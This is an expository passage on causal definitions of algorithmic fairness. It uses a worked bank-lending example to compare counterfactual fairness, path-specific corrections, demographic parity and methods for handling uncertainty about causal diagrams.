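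In the detailed model, Barnard is an ordinary feature of a CV, but nobody can explain what a women's college is without mentioning women. Similarly, if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right about prosecutors, an arrest record has no fixed meaning until the prosecutor knows whose it is. Mossé and colleagues consider the possibility that gender can't be broken down into more basic features, because gender, race and class may each be part of the others. They set that possibility aside, partly because we could treat gender as the higher level in one model and race as the higher level in another.

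The map also doesn't help much with the large changes that made the second objection strongest. It records which features go with being a man or a woman in a society as it is now. If as many men as women wore skirts to work, a skirt would no longer indicate a woman, and we would need a new map. We could draw one after the change happened, but we couldn't work it out from the old one.

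## What correction to a decision system does each diagram call for?

Whatever race and sex turn out to be, a bank that scores loan applicants has to decide how to treat the next person who applies. Suppose that it considers how long applicants have held their current job, and that the men average eight years and the women six. Ana has been in her job for six years and Ben has been in his for seven. They are otherwise alike. The bank can treat this variable in five ways:

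| What the bank does | Who comes out ahead | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves years in the score | Ben | Staying in a job makes people likelier to repay, and the path from sex through years is fair |
| Drops years from the score | Neither | Sex affects years, and years say nothing about repayment |
| Approves men and women with equal years equally often | Ben | The path through years is fair, but paths through other variables are not |
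| Takes out the part of years due to sex | Ana | Years say something about repayment, but the path from sex through years is unfair |
| Approves equal shares of men and women | Ana | Men and women repay equally often but the records suggest otherwise, or every path from sex is unfair |

In the last row, Ana ranks ahead of Ben if the bank takes the best applicants of each sex, because she is average for a woman and he is below average for a man.

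The first and third rows both favour Ben, but they differ in what else the score may contain. If the score also uses shopping records, from which a computer can often guess a person's sex, it may favour men over women with the same number of years. Deleting sex from the data doesn't prevent this. Baer, Gilbert and Wells point out in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) that postcodes, language and grades let an algorithm partly infer race or gender.

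Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, tests for this leftover influence by checking whether a ranking still depends on group among people with the same task-relevant features. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which studies credit decisions, matches people from different groups by merit, partly because accurate causal diagrams are hard to build. Neither method needs a full diagram, but someone still has to decide whether years in a job count as task-relevant, which is what Ana and the bank would argue about.

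### Counterfactual fairness

To take out the part of years due to sex, we need an equation. With *man* equal to 1 for men and 0 for women, suppose that:

years = 6 + 2 × *man* + *U*

*U* stands for everything else that affects how long someone keeps a job. Call it steadiness, and suppose that it is unrelated to sex and also makes people likelier to repay:

sex → years ← steadiness → repayment

Ana's steadiness, *U*, is 0. Ben's is −1, because he has been in his job one year less than the average man. If the chance of repayment on the bank's scale is 60 + 10 × *U*, Ana deserves 60 points and Ben 50. The bank lends to anyone with at least 55.

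The bank can't observe steadiness, so it predicts repayment from years. If half the applicants are women and steadiness has a standard deviation of two years, the best-fitting line is 4 + 8 × years. Ana gets 52 points and Ben gets 60. The bank therefore rejects Ana and lends to Ben, who is less likely to repay.

Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a person's prediction would have had the same distribution if their protected attribute had been different:

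P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a′*) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

Here *a* is the person's actual attribute, *x* is everything else the bank knows about them, and *Ŷ*(*a′*) is the prediction they would have received if their attribute had been *a′*. The equation must hold for every person, every prediction *y* and every possible *a′*.

We can check Ana's case in the same three steps we used for the woman who was 163 centimetres tall. For abduction, we infer her background from the facts, which gives *U* = 6 − 6 = 0. For action, we change her sex in the model. For prediction, we recalculate everything that follows, which gives 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 years in the job and a score of 4 + 8 × 8 = 68. She would have got the loan as a man, so the score is unfair to her.

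The remedy is to include each applicant's sex as an input to the model. The best fit is then 10 × years − 20 × *man*, which gives Ana 60 points whether she is a woman or a man, and gives Ben 50. Kusner and colleagues prove that this works for any linear model with this diagram. In their example, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents, while aggressive drivers are more likely to do both. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone overcharges people of that race, and adding race to the prediction removes the overcharge.

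Ben may well object that the bank took 20 points off him for being a man, which may legally be disparate treatment. The bank's defence is that seven years in a job indicates less steadiness in a man than in a woman. The strength of that defence depends on how accurate the equation is.

Adding one arrow changes the right correction. Suppose that time in a job also helps people repay, perhaps because it entitles them to redundancy pay:

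sex → years → repayment

years ← steadiness → repayment

If each year in a job adds five percentage points to the chance of repaying, a man as steady as Ana is ten points more likely to repay, because he has been in his job two years longer. A model that uses years and sex will reproduce this real difference, predicting 60% for her and 70% for him. Counterfactual fairness rules this out, and the most accurate prediction it allows is 65% for both, which is five points too high for the women and five too low for the men. Someone who thinks the path through years in the job is fair would keep the ten-point difference.

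*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that the unavoidable loss of accuracy depends entirely on how strongly the attribute and the outcome are related. In the first lending diagram they are unrelated, so the fair score loses no accuracy.

The safest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but there may not be any. Kusner and colleagues had this problem when predicting first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students, because they believed that race and sex affected both the entrance test and earlier grades. They tried two models with hidden variables. One assumed that a student's unobserved knowledge affects all the marks. The other, like our equation for years, treated whatever race and sex don't explain as the student's own contribution. The typical prediction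 error was 0.929 for the first and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. The second model was more accurate than the first because it assumed more, and they say that such assumptions generally can't be tested even by experiment.

Researchers are now extending counterfactual fairness to systems that make a series of decisions, as in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This matters in lending because a woman the bank rejects today will have a shorter credit history when she next applies than if it had lent to her.

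### Correcting only the unfair paths

Suppose the bank also considers income, and that its score is five points for each year in the job plus two points for each €100 of monthly income. Ana earns €2,000, so she scores 5 × 6 + 2 × 20 = 70. Sex affects her score in three ways:

sex → years → score

sex → years → income → score

sex → income → score

The bank thinks the first two are unfair, because employers push women out of jobs when they have children. It accepts the third, which comes from women working shorter hours.

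The method in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, by Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam, corrects the unfair part of each variable and carries that correction through to the variables it affects. Ana has two fewer years in a job because she is a woman, so her corrected figure is eight. If each year in a job adds €100 to income, the two added years also raise her income to €2,200. The method does not restore the €300 she loses through shorter hours. Her corrected score is 5 × 8 + 2 × 22 = 84. Full counterfactual fairness would also restore the €300, which would raise her score to 90.

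This correction keeps what is individual about Ana. Chiappa and Gillam point out that Nabi and Shpitser's method instead averages over every variable on an unfair path. If the bank had no other information, all women would get the same score, whether they had been in their jobs for two years or twelve. When the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status were removed on the Adult census data, accuracy fell from 82% to 72% with Nabi and Shpitser's method but stayed at about 80% with the individual correction.

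The correction can fail if the model's equations are wrong. Suppose that having children shortens women's time in a job only between the ages of 25 and 45, but the model subtracts the same two years at every age. Some of the effect of sex then ends up in *U*, which is meant to represent the applicant's own steadiness. Chiappa and Gillam reduce this problem by training the model to give its hidden variables similar distributions for men and women. With longer training, accuracy on the Adult data fell to 74%, no better than giving everyone the same answer. Their method also assumes that men and women are alike in steadiness, which someone who disagrees with the bank's diagram might deny.

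**Which counterpart?** Our equation adds two years for every woman, but real corrections have to come from an average over some population. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu asks which population it should be. She imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, who applies for a job. His white counterpart, Greg, might have one of three records:

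| How we construct Greg | Greg's school | Greg's average |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the name | Jamal's | 3.7 |
| Add the racial gap at Jamal's school | Jamal's | 3.9 |
| Add the national gap | A nearby, mostly white school | 3.82 |

If the employer calls back everyone with at least 3.85, only the second Greg gets a call, so only that comparison shows that the employer has wronged Jamal. Hu argues that causal facts can't determine which Greg to compare Jamal with, since all the gaps are equally real.

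Part of this problem is technical. The correction needs the effect of race along the unfair path, which may be larger or smaller than the gap in grades. The second and third Gregs also differ, since one represents how Jamal would have done if his own school had treated him as it treats white students, and the other represents how he would have done at a different school. An analyst can narrow the choice by saying which of these differences counts as the injustice.

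But that is a moral decision, and it still leaves open whether to use the average effect for all Black students at the school, for boys, or for students in Jamal's year. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, raise a similar question about a Black defendant called Bob but don't try to answer it. They ask whether the white Bob would have white parents, or white grandparents too, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

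Hu doubts that anyone reasons about racial equality by choosing between such averages. She would rather start with the outcomes we would expect from a just procedure, which brings us to the last row of the bank's table.

### Equal outcomes

Demographic parity requires a system to approve each group at the same rate, and it needs no causal diagram. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that it is nearly equivalent to counterfactual fairness. In their experiments, two simple methods that preserved each person's rank within their group were fairer and more accurate than three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness.

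One of the people who proposed counterfactual fairness disagrees. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that a score can satisfy demographic parity and still be counterfactually unfair to individuals. Suppose that half the women have been in their jobs for five years and half for seven, while half the men have seven and half have nine. The bank approves women with seven years and men with nine, so it approves 50% of each. Here are two accounts of what would happen if the women were men:

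| A woman's years | As a man, if everyone gains two years | As a man, if the gain varies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (rejected) | 7 (rejected) | 9 (approved) |
| 7 (approved) | 9 (approved) | 7 (rejected) |

Both accounts fit the records. They would also fit a hypothetical experiment that assigned people's sex at random, because half the men have seven years and half have nine under both accounts. The bank treats every woman as it would have treated her as a man under the first account, but treats no woman that way under the second.

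The second account is rather contrived, and many people would accept the assumption that a woman who is steady would also have been steady had she been a man. Silva accepts that the two definitions can coincide under strong assumptions like that one. But their agreement then depends on the assumption, and a bank that reports only its approval rates hasn't told anyone that it is assuming this.

Counterfactual fairness does not always require equal approval rates. If the women who apply happen to be older than the men, and age is a confounder, a fair score may use age, which can lead to a higher approval rate for women. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that, in one type of causal model, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of a particular variable. The paper uses this result to correct an existing model's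 predictions, with guarantees that hold for limited amounts of data.

**How the records became biased.** Anthis and Veitch connect counterfactual fairness to two other group measures as well. Equalised odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same actual outcome, such as those who repaid. Calibration requires that the same prediction be right equally often in each group. Which of the three matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data came to associate the attribute with the outcome:

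| Source of the association | Example | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Illness and social position both affect who gets a laboratory test, and the data cover only people tested | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Finances and group both affect who uses a bank, and the data cover only its customers | Calibration |

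To see why selection on the label calls for equalised odds, suppose that 100 men and 100 women borrow money and 50 of each repay. A credit register keeps every record except half of those for loans that women repaid, so it covers 100 men and 75 women. Using a score, a lender approves 80% of the people who repay and 20% of those who don't, among both men and women. In the register, the lender approves 50 of the 100 men (50%) but only 30 of the 75 women (40%).

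The score treats men and women alike, and the gap comes from the missing records. A regulator who required equal approval rates in the register would make the lender favour women over men who were just as likely to repay. The equalised odds test gives the correct result, because the rates are 80% and 20% for both sexes.

Biased records also make a fair score look less accurate than it is. Anthis and Veitch added an invented protected attribute to the Adult data and introduced each kind of bias artificially. Under selection on the label, an ordinary model classified 87.7% of the biased records correctly, and a counterfactually fair model 86.1%. On unbiased records the fair model did better, with 86.6% correct against 85.7%. They prove that the fair model is the most accurate possible on unbiased data under either kind of selection. For selection on the label, the proof also requires the overall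 rate of the outcome to be the same in the biased and unbiased data. They have no such guarantee for measurement error.

These matches depend on faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't happen to cancel out, which *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes as sometimes too strict. They also require that the attribute have no effect on the true outcome, so they don't cover the second lending diagram, in which women are less likely to repay because they have had less time in their jobs.

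People often disagree mainly about whether the groups really differ. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes what a decision-maker wants to know, such as steadiness, from what the records contain, such as years in a job. Nobody observes steadiness, so the bank has to make an assumption about it. It might assume that "what you see is what you get", so that Ben, with seven years, is steadier than Ana, with six. Or it might assume that "we're all equal", so that men and women are equally steady on average and the two-year gap between them in the records is a distortion.

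Each belief supports a different mechanism: under the first, the bank should treat people with similar records similarly, and under the second, it should treat the two groups alike. Friedler and colleagues prove that each mechanism achieves its aim if the belief behind it is true. No mechanism is safe under both beliefs. If the men are steadier and the bank equalises its approvals anyway, it turns away men in favour of less steady women. If the groups are equally steady and the bank relies on years, it turns away steady women.

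Under the first belief, the diagram has no direct arrow from sex to years, and under the second, it has no arrow from sex to steadiness. Both arrows may exist, in which case the bank would have to know how much of the two-year gap comes from each. It can't work that out from its records of sex and years.

"We're all equal" can also express a decision to treat groups as equal even if they differ. A college might acknowledge that applicants from poor schools are less well prepared, but disregard this because nobody chooses their school. Friedler and colleagues use the same mathematics for both readings. In an argument, however, better data on applicants' abilities could refute the belief that the groups are equal, but not the decision to treat them as equal.

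### Can a fair policy be worse for everyone?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues object to building systems around causal definitions of fairness at all. They imagine a college that knows each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and test scores. The people running the college all want more graduates, and some also want more students from an underrepresented group.

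In this example, only a lottery satisfies counterfactual fairness. Suppose the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 70%. The definition requires that applicants with that chance would also have had a 70% chance, on average, if they had been of the other race. If any of them might then have had any test score, that average covers everybody in the other group. Nobody's chance exceeds 70%, so everyone in that group must have a chance of exactly 70%. The same argument, starting from that group, shows that everyone in the first group has a 70% chance too.

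To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. High scorers graduate 80% of the time and low scorers 40%. Group A has 60 high scorers and group B, which is underrepresented, has 40.

| Policy | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 49 high scorers from A; all 40 high scorers and 11 low scorers from B | 49 | 51 | 76 |

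The second policy is better for everyone who cares about graduates, diversity or both. Economists say that it Pareto dominates the lottery.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove more generally that policies satisfying path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, are almost always dominated in this way. The same is true of policies that satisfy either of two definitions based on who would graduate if admitted. One of these, counterfactual equalised odds, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate, and also among those who wouldn't. An efficient college sets a cutoff for each group. The number of places and the requirement for applicants who would graduate together fix both cutoffs, so admission rates among those who wouldn't graduate can be equal only by coincidence.

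The theorem assumes that the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, and that they can differ only in how much they value diversity. It also assumes that the applicants' expected value to the college varies smoothly instead of clustering at a few levels. "Almost always" means that exceptions exist but would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The general theorem does not cover a weaker definition, which requires the rejected applicants in each group to have been equally likely to graduate, but that definition still fails in some common cases.

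The lottery result also has an exception, and our bank is an example. If changing someone's race or sex shifts their score by a fixed amount, a policy can be counterfactually fair by setting cutoffs that differ by that amount. The bank does this with its corrected score when it lends to women with 5.5 years in a job and men with 7.5. The general theorem doesn't apply to the bank either, because it assumes that people's counterfactual scores aren't tied so exactly to their actual ones. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect fixed shifts to be rare, and they are probably right about test scores. Many counterfactually fair systems therefore avoid the lottery only because their designers assumed a simple equation in which the shift is fixed.

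Plečko and Bareinboim largely accept the conclusion that fairness reduces utility. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) they argue that the two almost always conflict and offer a systematic way to analyse the conflict. On that view, the theorem establishes that a college will lose some utility by being fair, but not whether it should accept that loss.

Others question how the critics measure what is lost. If a college graduates fewer Black students because its teachers mark them down, the expected number of graduates already reflects that discrimination, and a policy that maximises this number looks better than it is. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) argues that the goal itself is at fault. It describes cases in which every counterfactually fair policy still seems unfair, so restricting how a system pursues a bad goal may not be enough to make its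 decisions fair.

The theorem also covers only people who judge a policy by whom it admits. "Worse for everyone" therefore doesn't include someone who thinks that race should never affect an applicant's chances, whatever the results. That person has a coherent reason to reject the second policy in the table, which admits 11 low scorers from group B ahead of 11 high scorers from group A. But they probably wouldn't want the lottery either, since it gives the best and worst prepared applicants the same chance.

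Nilforoshan and colleagues would use causal reasoning to predict what each policy would achieve, and make diversity part of the goal instead of restricting the policy. They acknowledge that this is difficult too. The college would have to estimate how many of the applicants it usually rejects would have graduated, and its staff would have to agree on how many graduates they would give up to admit one more student from group B.

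## What should be done when several diagrams remain defensible?

The bank that scores applicants by their years in a job knows that the men average two years more than the women, but it may not know why. Being a man may add both years, or it may add only one, with the other coming from age because the men who apply are older. If the bank doesn't record age, both diagrams fit its data. For the score to be counterfactually fair, changing a person's sex must leave their score the same. Suppose each year in a job is worth 10 points. To meet this requirement, the bank would have to take 20 points off each man's score under the first diagram and 10 under the second.

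Researchers have suggested four responses. The bank could look for a score that is roughly fair under every diagram, or report how much its verdict depends on its assumptions. It could also leave the disagreement unresolved and measure its effects, or limit what anyone may claim based on one diagram.

### A score that is nearly fair in every diagram

The first approach comes from *When Worlds Collide* (2017), by Russell, Kusner and colleagues. They start from the problem that a score can rarely be exactly fair under several diagrams at once. Let the bank's score be *w* × years + *v* × *man*, where *man* is 1 for men and 0 for women. If we change a woman into a man, her score changes by:

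first diagram: 2*w* + *v*

second diagram: *w* + *v*

Both changes are zero only if *w* and *v* are zero, and then everybody gets the same score. Each further diagram can add another condition like these, and the bank ends up learning nothing about anyone from a score that has to satisfy all of them.

Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, ε. Write *f* for the score and *x*(*a*) for the characteristics a person would have if their protected attribute were *a*. Under every diagram on the list, and for every person, the score must satisfy:

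|*f*(*x*(*a*), *a*) − *f*(*x*(*a′*), *a′*)| ≤ ε

Some models give only a range of possible counterfactual characteristics for each person. For these models, the difference must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a second tolerance.

With a tolerance of five points, the bank can keep awarding 10 points for each year in a job and subtract 15 points from men's scores. Changing a woman into a man would then raise her score by five points under the first diagram and lower it by five under the second. With a tolerance of one point, the bank could award at most two points a year, so the score would make much less use of time in a job.

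To find such a score, a computer minimises:

average prediction error + λ × average of max(0, |difference| − ε), added up over the diagrams

The second term is zero for anyone whose two scores differ by no more than the tolerance. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness, and Russell and colleagues look for the smallest λ that meets the constraint.

They tried this on the law school survey, using the two models from the original work on counterfactual fairness, and on the COMPAS records, using two diagrams that differed in some of their arrows. They accepted a predictor if it met the constraint for 95% of people. On the COMPAS data, even the strict settings predicted much better than giving everyone the same answer. As the tolerance grew, accuracy approached that of a model with no fairness constraint.

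A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a list of candidate models, with no explanation of where the list comes from. This is a serious limitation because the tolerance guarantees nothing if the true diagram isn't on the list.

**Worst cases over groups of variables.** *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) instead gets the list of possible diagrams from the data. Drawing arrows among individual variables takes many statistical tests, and their errors accumulate. Chikahara therefore groups related variables, such as all of a job applicant's medical results, and uses a discovery algorithm to draw arrows only between the groups.

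The data may not show whether a group of variables next to the protected attribute in the diagram is a cause of the attribute or an effect of it. One method lists the possible sets of causes of the attribute and adjusts for each set in turn. Each time, it estimates how much predictions would differ if everybody were given one value of the attribute rather than another. It then penalises the prediction model for the largest difference. Because these differences come from changing the attribute for everybody, the method tests fairness between groups of people rather than to each individual.

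Suppose a computer recommends the salaries in the salary table, and we don't know whether management is a mediator or a confounder. Group A is €350 behind if management is a mediator and €175 ahead if it is a confounder. Adding €350 to every salary in group A would close the first gap but widen the second to €525. Under a worst-case penalty, the best flat rise is €87.50, which leaves group A €262.50 behind in the first case or €262.50 ahead in the second. If the computer treats the two groups alike at each job level, it can remove both gaps only by recommending the same salary for managers and everybody else.

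So this method also pushes a system to ignore whatever people disagree about, though in practice the loss in predictive performance can be small. On the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, Chikahara's method reduced measured unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065, while the AUC fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the Adult census data, unfairness fell from 0.030 to 0.014 and the AUC from 0.874 to 0.829.

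Nobody knows the true diagram for either data set, so Chikahara measured unfairness with diagrams from earlier research. The evaluation therefore relied on a single diagram for each data set, even though the method is meant to avoid doing so. The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes, and the user has to choose groups that don't create loops.

### How wrong would the assumptions have to be?

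Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) use sensitivity analysis in *The Fragility of Fairness* rather than look for a compromise. They ask how far an assumption could be wrong before a fairness check stops being informative.

The auditor first adds a possible source of error to the diagram, such as incorrect records of who reoffended. Next, the auditor sets a limit on the error, for example that at most 5% of the records are wrong. A program then finds the lowest and highest values the fairness measure could take across all models that fit the data and stay within that limit. Repeating this with larger limits shows when the range becomes too wide to be useful.

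One study examined three sources of error. The recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the one that matters, as when a firm uses biased performance reviews to measure how good its employees are. The data may leave out part of the population. The organisation's other policies may also affect the outcome, as when a bank charges women higher interest and then finds that they default more often. The study covered 14 data sets that fairness researchers commonly use. All of them had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

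Small errors can have large effects. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on the Adult data to satisfy equalised odds, which compares people with the same actual outcome. When they allowed for up to 5% of the outcomes being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing, the upper limit on unfairness reached the measure's maximum.

Suppose a data set covers 1,000 people and records 40 of the women as high earners. A model picks out 80% of the high earners of each sex, including 32 of these women. If 50 records may be wrong, all 40 women might really be low earners, and the real high earners might be 10 other women, none of whom the model picked. Its success rate for high-earning women would then be zero. Measures that depend on the outcome are vulnerable to such errors, and Fawkes and colleagues found that demographic parity, which ignores the outcome, was more robust.

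That arrangement of errors is extremely unlikely, and an upper limit describes only the worst case. To get a narrower range, the auditor must assume more about the errors. With the COMPAS data, Fawkes and colleagues narrowed the range considerably by assuming that, within each racial group, the chance of a recording error depended only on whether the person had reoffended. They warn that unrealistic assumptions give "a false sense of security" and recommend first running the analysis with as few assumptions as possible. The same danger applies to Valério and colleagues' audits, whose narrow intervals resulted from fixing which variables came first.

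Fawkes and colleagues vary the amount of error within a given diagram, not a variable's role as a confounder or mediator. When only the role is in doubt, the auditor can report both results, −€350 and +€175. Sensitivity analysis is more useful when the conclusion depends on how large something is. In the salary example, women managers earn €350 more than the men. If a year's experience is worth €100, the women would need 3.5 more years of experience than the men to account for that advantage. If the investigator reports this figure, both sides can check it against the personnel files.

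### Leaving the disagreement in place

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception*, propose studying disagreement itself, whereas the approaches above treat it as an obstacle to a verdict. They explicitly contrast their approach with Russell and colleagues'. For example, two admissions officers have to choose between two applicants with equal scores. One officer believes that an applicant's neighbourhood affects their test results, and the other doesn't. They read the same files but reach different answers about how an applicant from another neighbourhood would have done.

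Alvarez and Ruggieri say causal perception occurs when two people's causal models imply probabilities that differ by more than a chosen threshold, either for what is observed or for what would follow from an intervention. The disagreement is structural if the people draw different arrows, and parametrical if they draw the same arrows but disagree about the strength of an effect. We also have to choose a reference view before we can call either person biased.

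In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) tried this on the German Credit data with two simulated loan officers. Both officers' diagrams had arrows from gender to applicants' finances and the loans they asked for, and from those to credit risk. One also had an arrow directly from gender to credit risk. Álvarez fitted a model based on each diagram to 700 applicants and applied both to the other 300, approving anyone with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

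| Simulated officer's diagram | Women approved | Men approved | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the arrow from gender to risk | 24% | 83% | 59 points | 0.563 |
| Without it | 44% | 61% | 17 points | 0.555 |

The officers were almost equally accurate but made different decisions about 65 of the 300 applicants. A bank choosing between the models by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either, although the choice greatly affects its women customers.

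The size of the difference depends partly on the cutoff. When Álvarez set everyone's gender to female, the two models' predictions differed by only about five percentage points, and by less than three when everyone was male. Many predictions were probably close to the 70% cutoff, so a small shift was enough to reverse the decision. Both models were also little better than chance, so a real lender would be unlikely to use either.

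The experiment also doesn't separate believing that gender affects credit risk from using gender to make decisions. The first officer does both, but a real officer could hold that belief and still refuse to count an applicant's gender against her. The officers disagree about whether an arrow exists, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would matter if they disagreed about whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator.

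Deleting the arrow doesn't always reduce the effect of gender. With a more flexible prediction model, the effect of switching everybody's gender was larger without the arrow (0.111) than with it (0.077). The model had recovered information about gender from the applicants' finances.

Whether the officers disagree depends on the measure used. Álvarez applied three standard measures of the distance between distributions, counting anything above 0.1 as disagreement. One measure gave 0.039, which counts as agreement, while the other two gave 0.428 and 0.591, which count as disagreement. Álvarez recommends reporting all three, and accepts that preferring one officer's model is a moral judgement rather than a result of the calculation.

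Álvarez objects to merging the models because this assumes that one of them is correct and treats disagreement as noise. The objection is reasonable if the officers disagree about what is fair, but it is weaker here because whether gender directly affects repayment is a factual question that better evidence could settle. The bank also has to give each applicant one answer. It could use the comparison to find the 65 people whose loans depend on which officer reads the file, and have someone review those files again.

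### Limiting what anyone may claim

Zanna and colleagues describe how a finding that holds only under one diagram can lose its qualifications as it passes from an analyst to a manager, until the firm announces that its system is fair. Under their principle of causal humility, analysts should disclose the assumptions that matter, and others should be able to challenge those assumptions with defensible alternatives. "Unresolved" should be an acceptable result, and claims should have more authority when the evidence for them is stronger.

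Three discovery algorithms produced different diagrams from the same variables in the Adult data. PC and GES both drew a direct arrow from sex to income, and PC also found several indirect paths from sex through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES found no path from race to income that follows the arrows. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, left nearly everything undetermined. Of the four attributes studied (race, sex, age and marital status), only marital status had a path to income in its diagram with every arrowhead settled.

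Different algorithms can therefore find a path, find none or leave the question unresolved. Somebody who had run only GES could accurately report that it found no path from race to income among these variables, which don't include inherited wealth or employers' prejudices. That result wouldn't justify reporting that race doesn't affect income.

To keep such qualifications attached to a result, Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card. It records the claim and its purpose, the diagrams considered, the assumptions and omissions, how far the result changes under alternatives, the status of the claim, and what the organisation did about it. The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and it applies to one claim rather than to a whole diagram. For the lender whose approval rates differed between church members and other applicants, the central part of a card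 might read:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Church members get loans less often | Stable | The files show 49% against 64% |
| The lender treats members and others alike within each district | Assumption-sensitive | Approval rates are equal, but a hidden common cause of district and loans could conceal a difference |
| Membership lowers a person's chance of a loan | Unresolved | True if membership affects where people live, false if people take up their neighbours' religion |

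A regulator would learn more from this than from a certificate that the lender was fair. But Zanna and colleagues haven't tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards properly. They acknowledge that the outputs of their three algorithms aren't equally credible, but they have no general rule for deciding which alternative diagrams are plausible enough to count. Without one, a firm that wants an unresolved result can get it by adding a weak diagram to the comparison.

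### Factual uncertainty and moral disagreement

Whether being a man adds one year or two to an applicant's time in a job is a factual question, even if the bank can't answer it from its own files. One of the two diagrams may be right, and evidence could favour it. A compromise makes sense here because it limits the damage whichever diagram is true. A sensitivity analysis also makes sense because it shows the bank what it most needs to find out.

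The bank could also give each diagram a probability and average the fair scores. If it thought the first diagram 90% likely, it would take 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 points off the men. Russell and colleagues argue against this because the averaged score may be very unfair under one of the diagrams. Here, taking off 19 points would be one point too generous to men under the first diagram and nine points too harsh under the second. A regulator may also require the bank to limit the worst case. These are good reasons to be careful with averages, but the probabilities are still meaningful, and the bank can revise the 90% if it later learns the applicants' ages.

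Moral disagreement is different. Suppose two managers agree that being a man adds two years in the job. One thinks this path is unfair and wants to take 20 points off men's scores. The other thinks people have earned their years, however they got them, and wants to take off nothing. Russell and colleagues say their method can handle disputes about which paths are unfair, by treating each view as another model. The compromise here is to take off 10 points. The first manager would say that this leaves women 10 points behind, and the second would say that it penalises men by 10 points for being men.

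In the factual case, the bank accepted a small error because it didn't know which diagram was true. Here neither manager is in doubt, and both consider the result unfair. It's also unclear what the weights in the average would mean. A weight of 70% on the first manager's view can't be the probability that a study would confirm it, since no study of job tenure could. It might be the share of the bank's managers who hold that view. The average would then be a kind of vote among managers, and the bank would have to explain why applicants don't get a vote too.

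One person who is unsure whether the path is unfair might reasonably give some weight to each view, but that doesn't justify imposing the same weights on two people who are sure. Worst-case methods have the opposite fault. They effectively give everybody a veto, because anyone could push the bank towards giving all applicants the same score by adding an extreme view to the list.

It therefore seems better to keep moral views separate, calculate what each implies, and leave the choice between them to someone with the authority to make it. Álvarez and Ruggieri's approach suits the first part of this, but it doesn't determine which view to choose. Zanna and colleagues likewise separate the technical analysis from the final decision, and think that judging which paths are acceptable may require lawyers, outside experts and the people affected.

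Separating the two questions can also save work. The second manager would deduct nothing from men's scores whether being a man adds one year or two, so if the bank adopts that manager's view, it doesn't need to settle the factual dispute. If it adopts the first manager's view, the answer changes every male applicant's score by 10 points.

### The cost of waiting

An auditor who reports that a question is unresolved hasn't stopped the system people are complaining about. Suppose that 1,000 church members apply to the lender each year. If membership affects where people live, it lowers their chance of approval by 15 percentage points, so they lose 150 loans a year and would lose 300 during a two-year investigation. If people instead take up their neighbours' religion, they would lose no loans because of their membership during that time.

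The lender can act before it knows which diagram is true. If the two diagrams are equally likely, it can expect people to lose 75 loans a year because of their membership. Suppose that re-examining refusals in the south would restore those loans and cost €30,000 a year. The lender would pay €400 for each loan it expected to restore, and could stop if new evidence counted against the measure. Averaging over the diagrams is useful here because it helps the lender choose a temporary measure. Whether the lender should pay for something that landlords started is a separate, moral question.

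Zanna and colleagues say that uncertainty about serious harm may justify extra precaution rather than inaction. They would also consider how reversible the harm is, what alternatives exist and whether the organisation can monitor the results. They warn that organisations may play down uncertainty when they want approval for a system and emphasise it when they want to delay a remedy. One safeguard would be to decide before an audit what will happen if the result is unresolved, and how long that arrangement will last.

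Courts can't leave a case undecided, so they use the burden of proof to determine who loses when two explanations remain plausible, as happened to the plaintiffs in the Harvard case. An auditor has no such rule unless somebody supplies one, and without it the uncertainty harms whoever the current system disadvantages.

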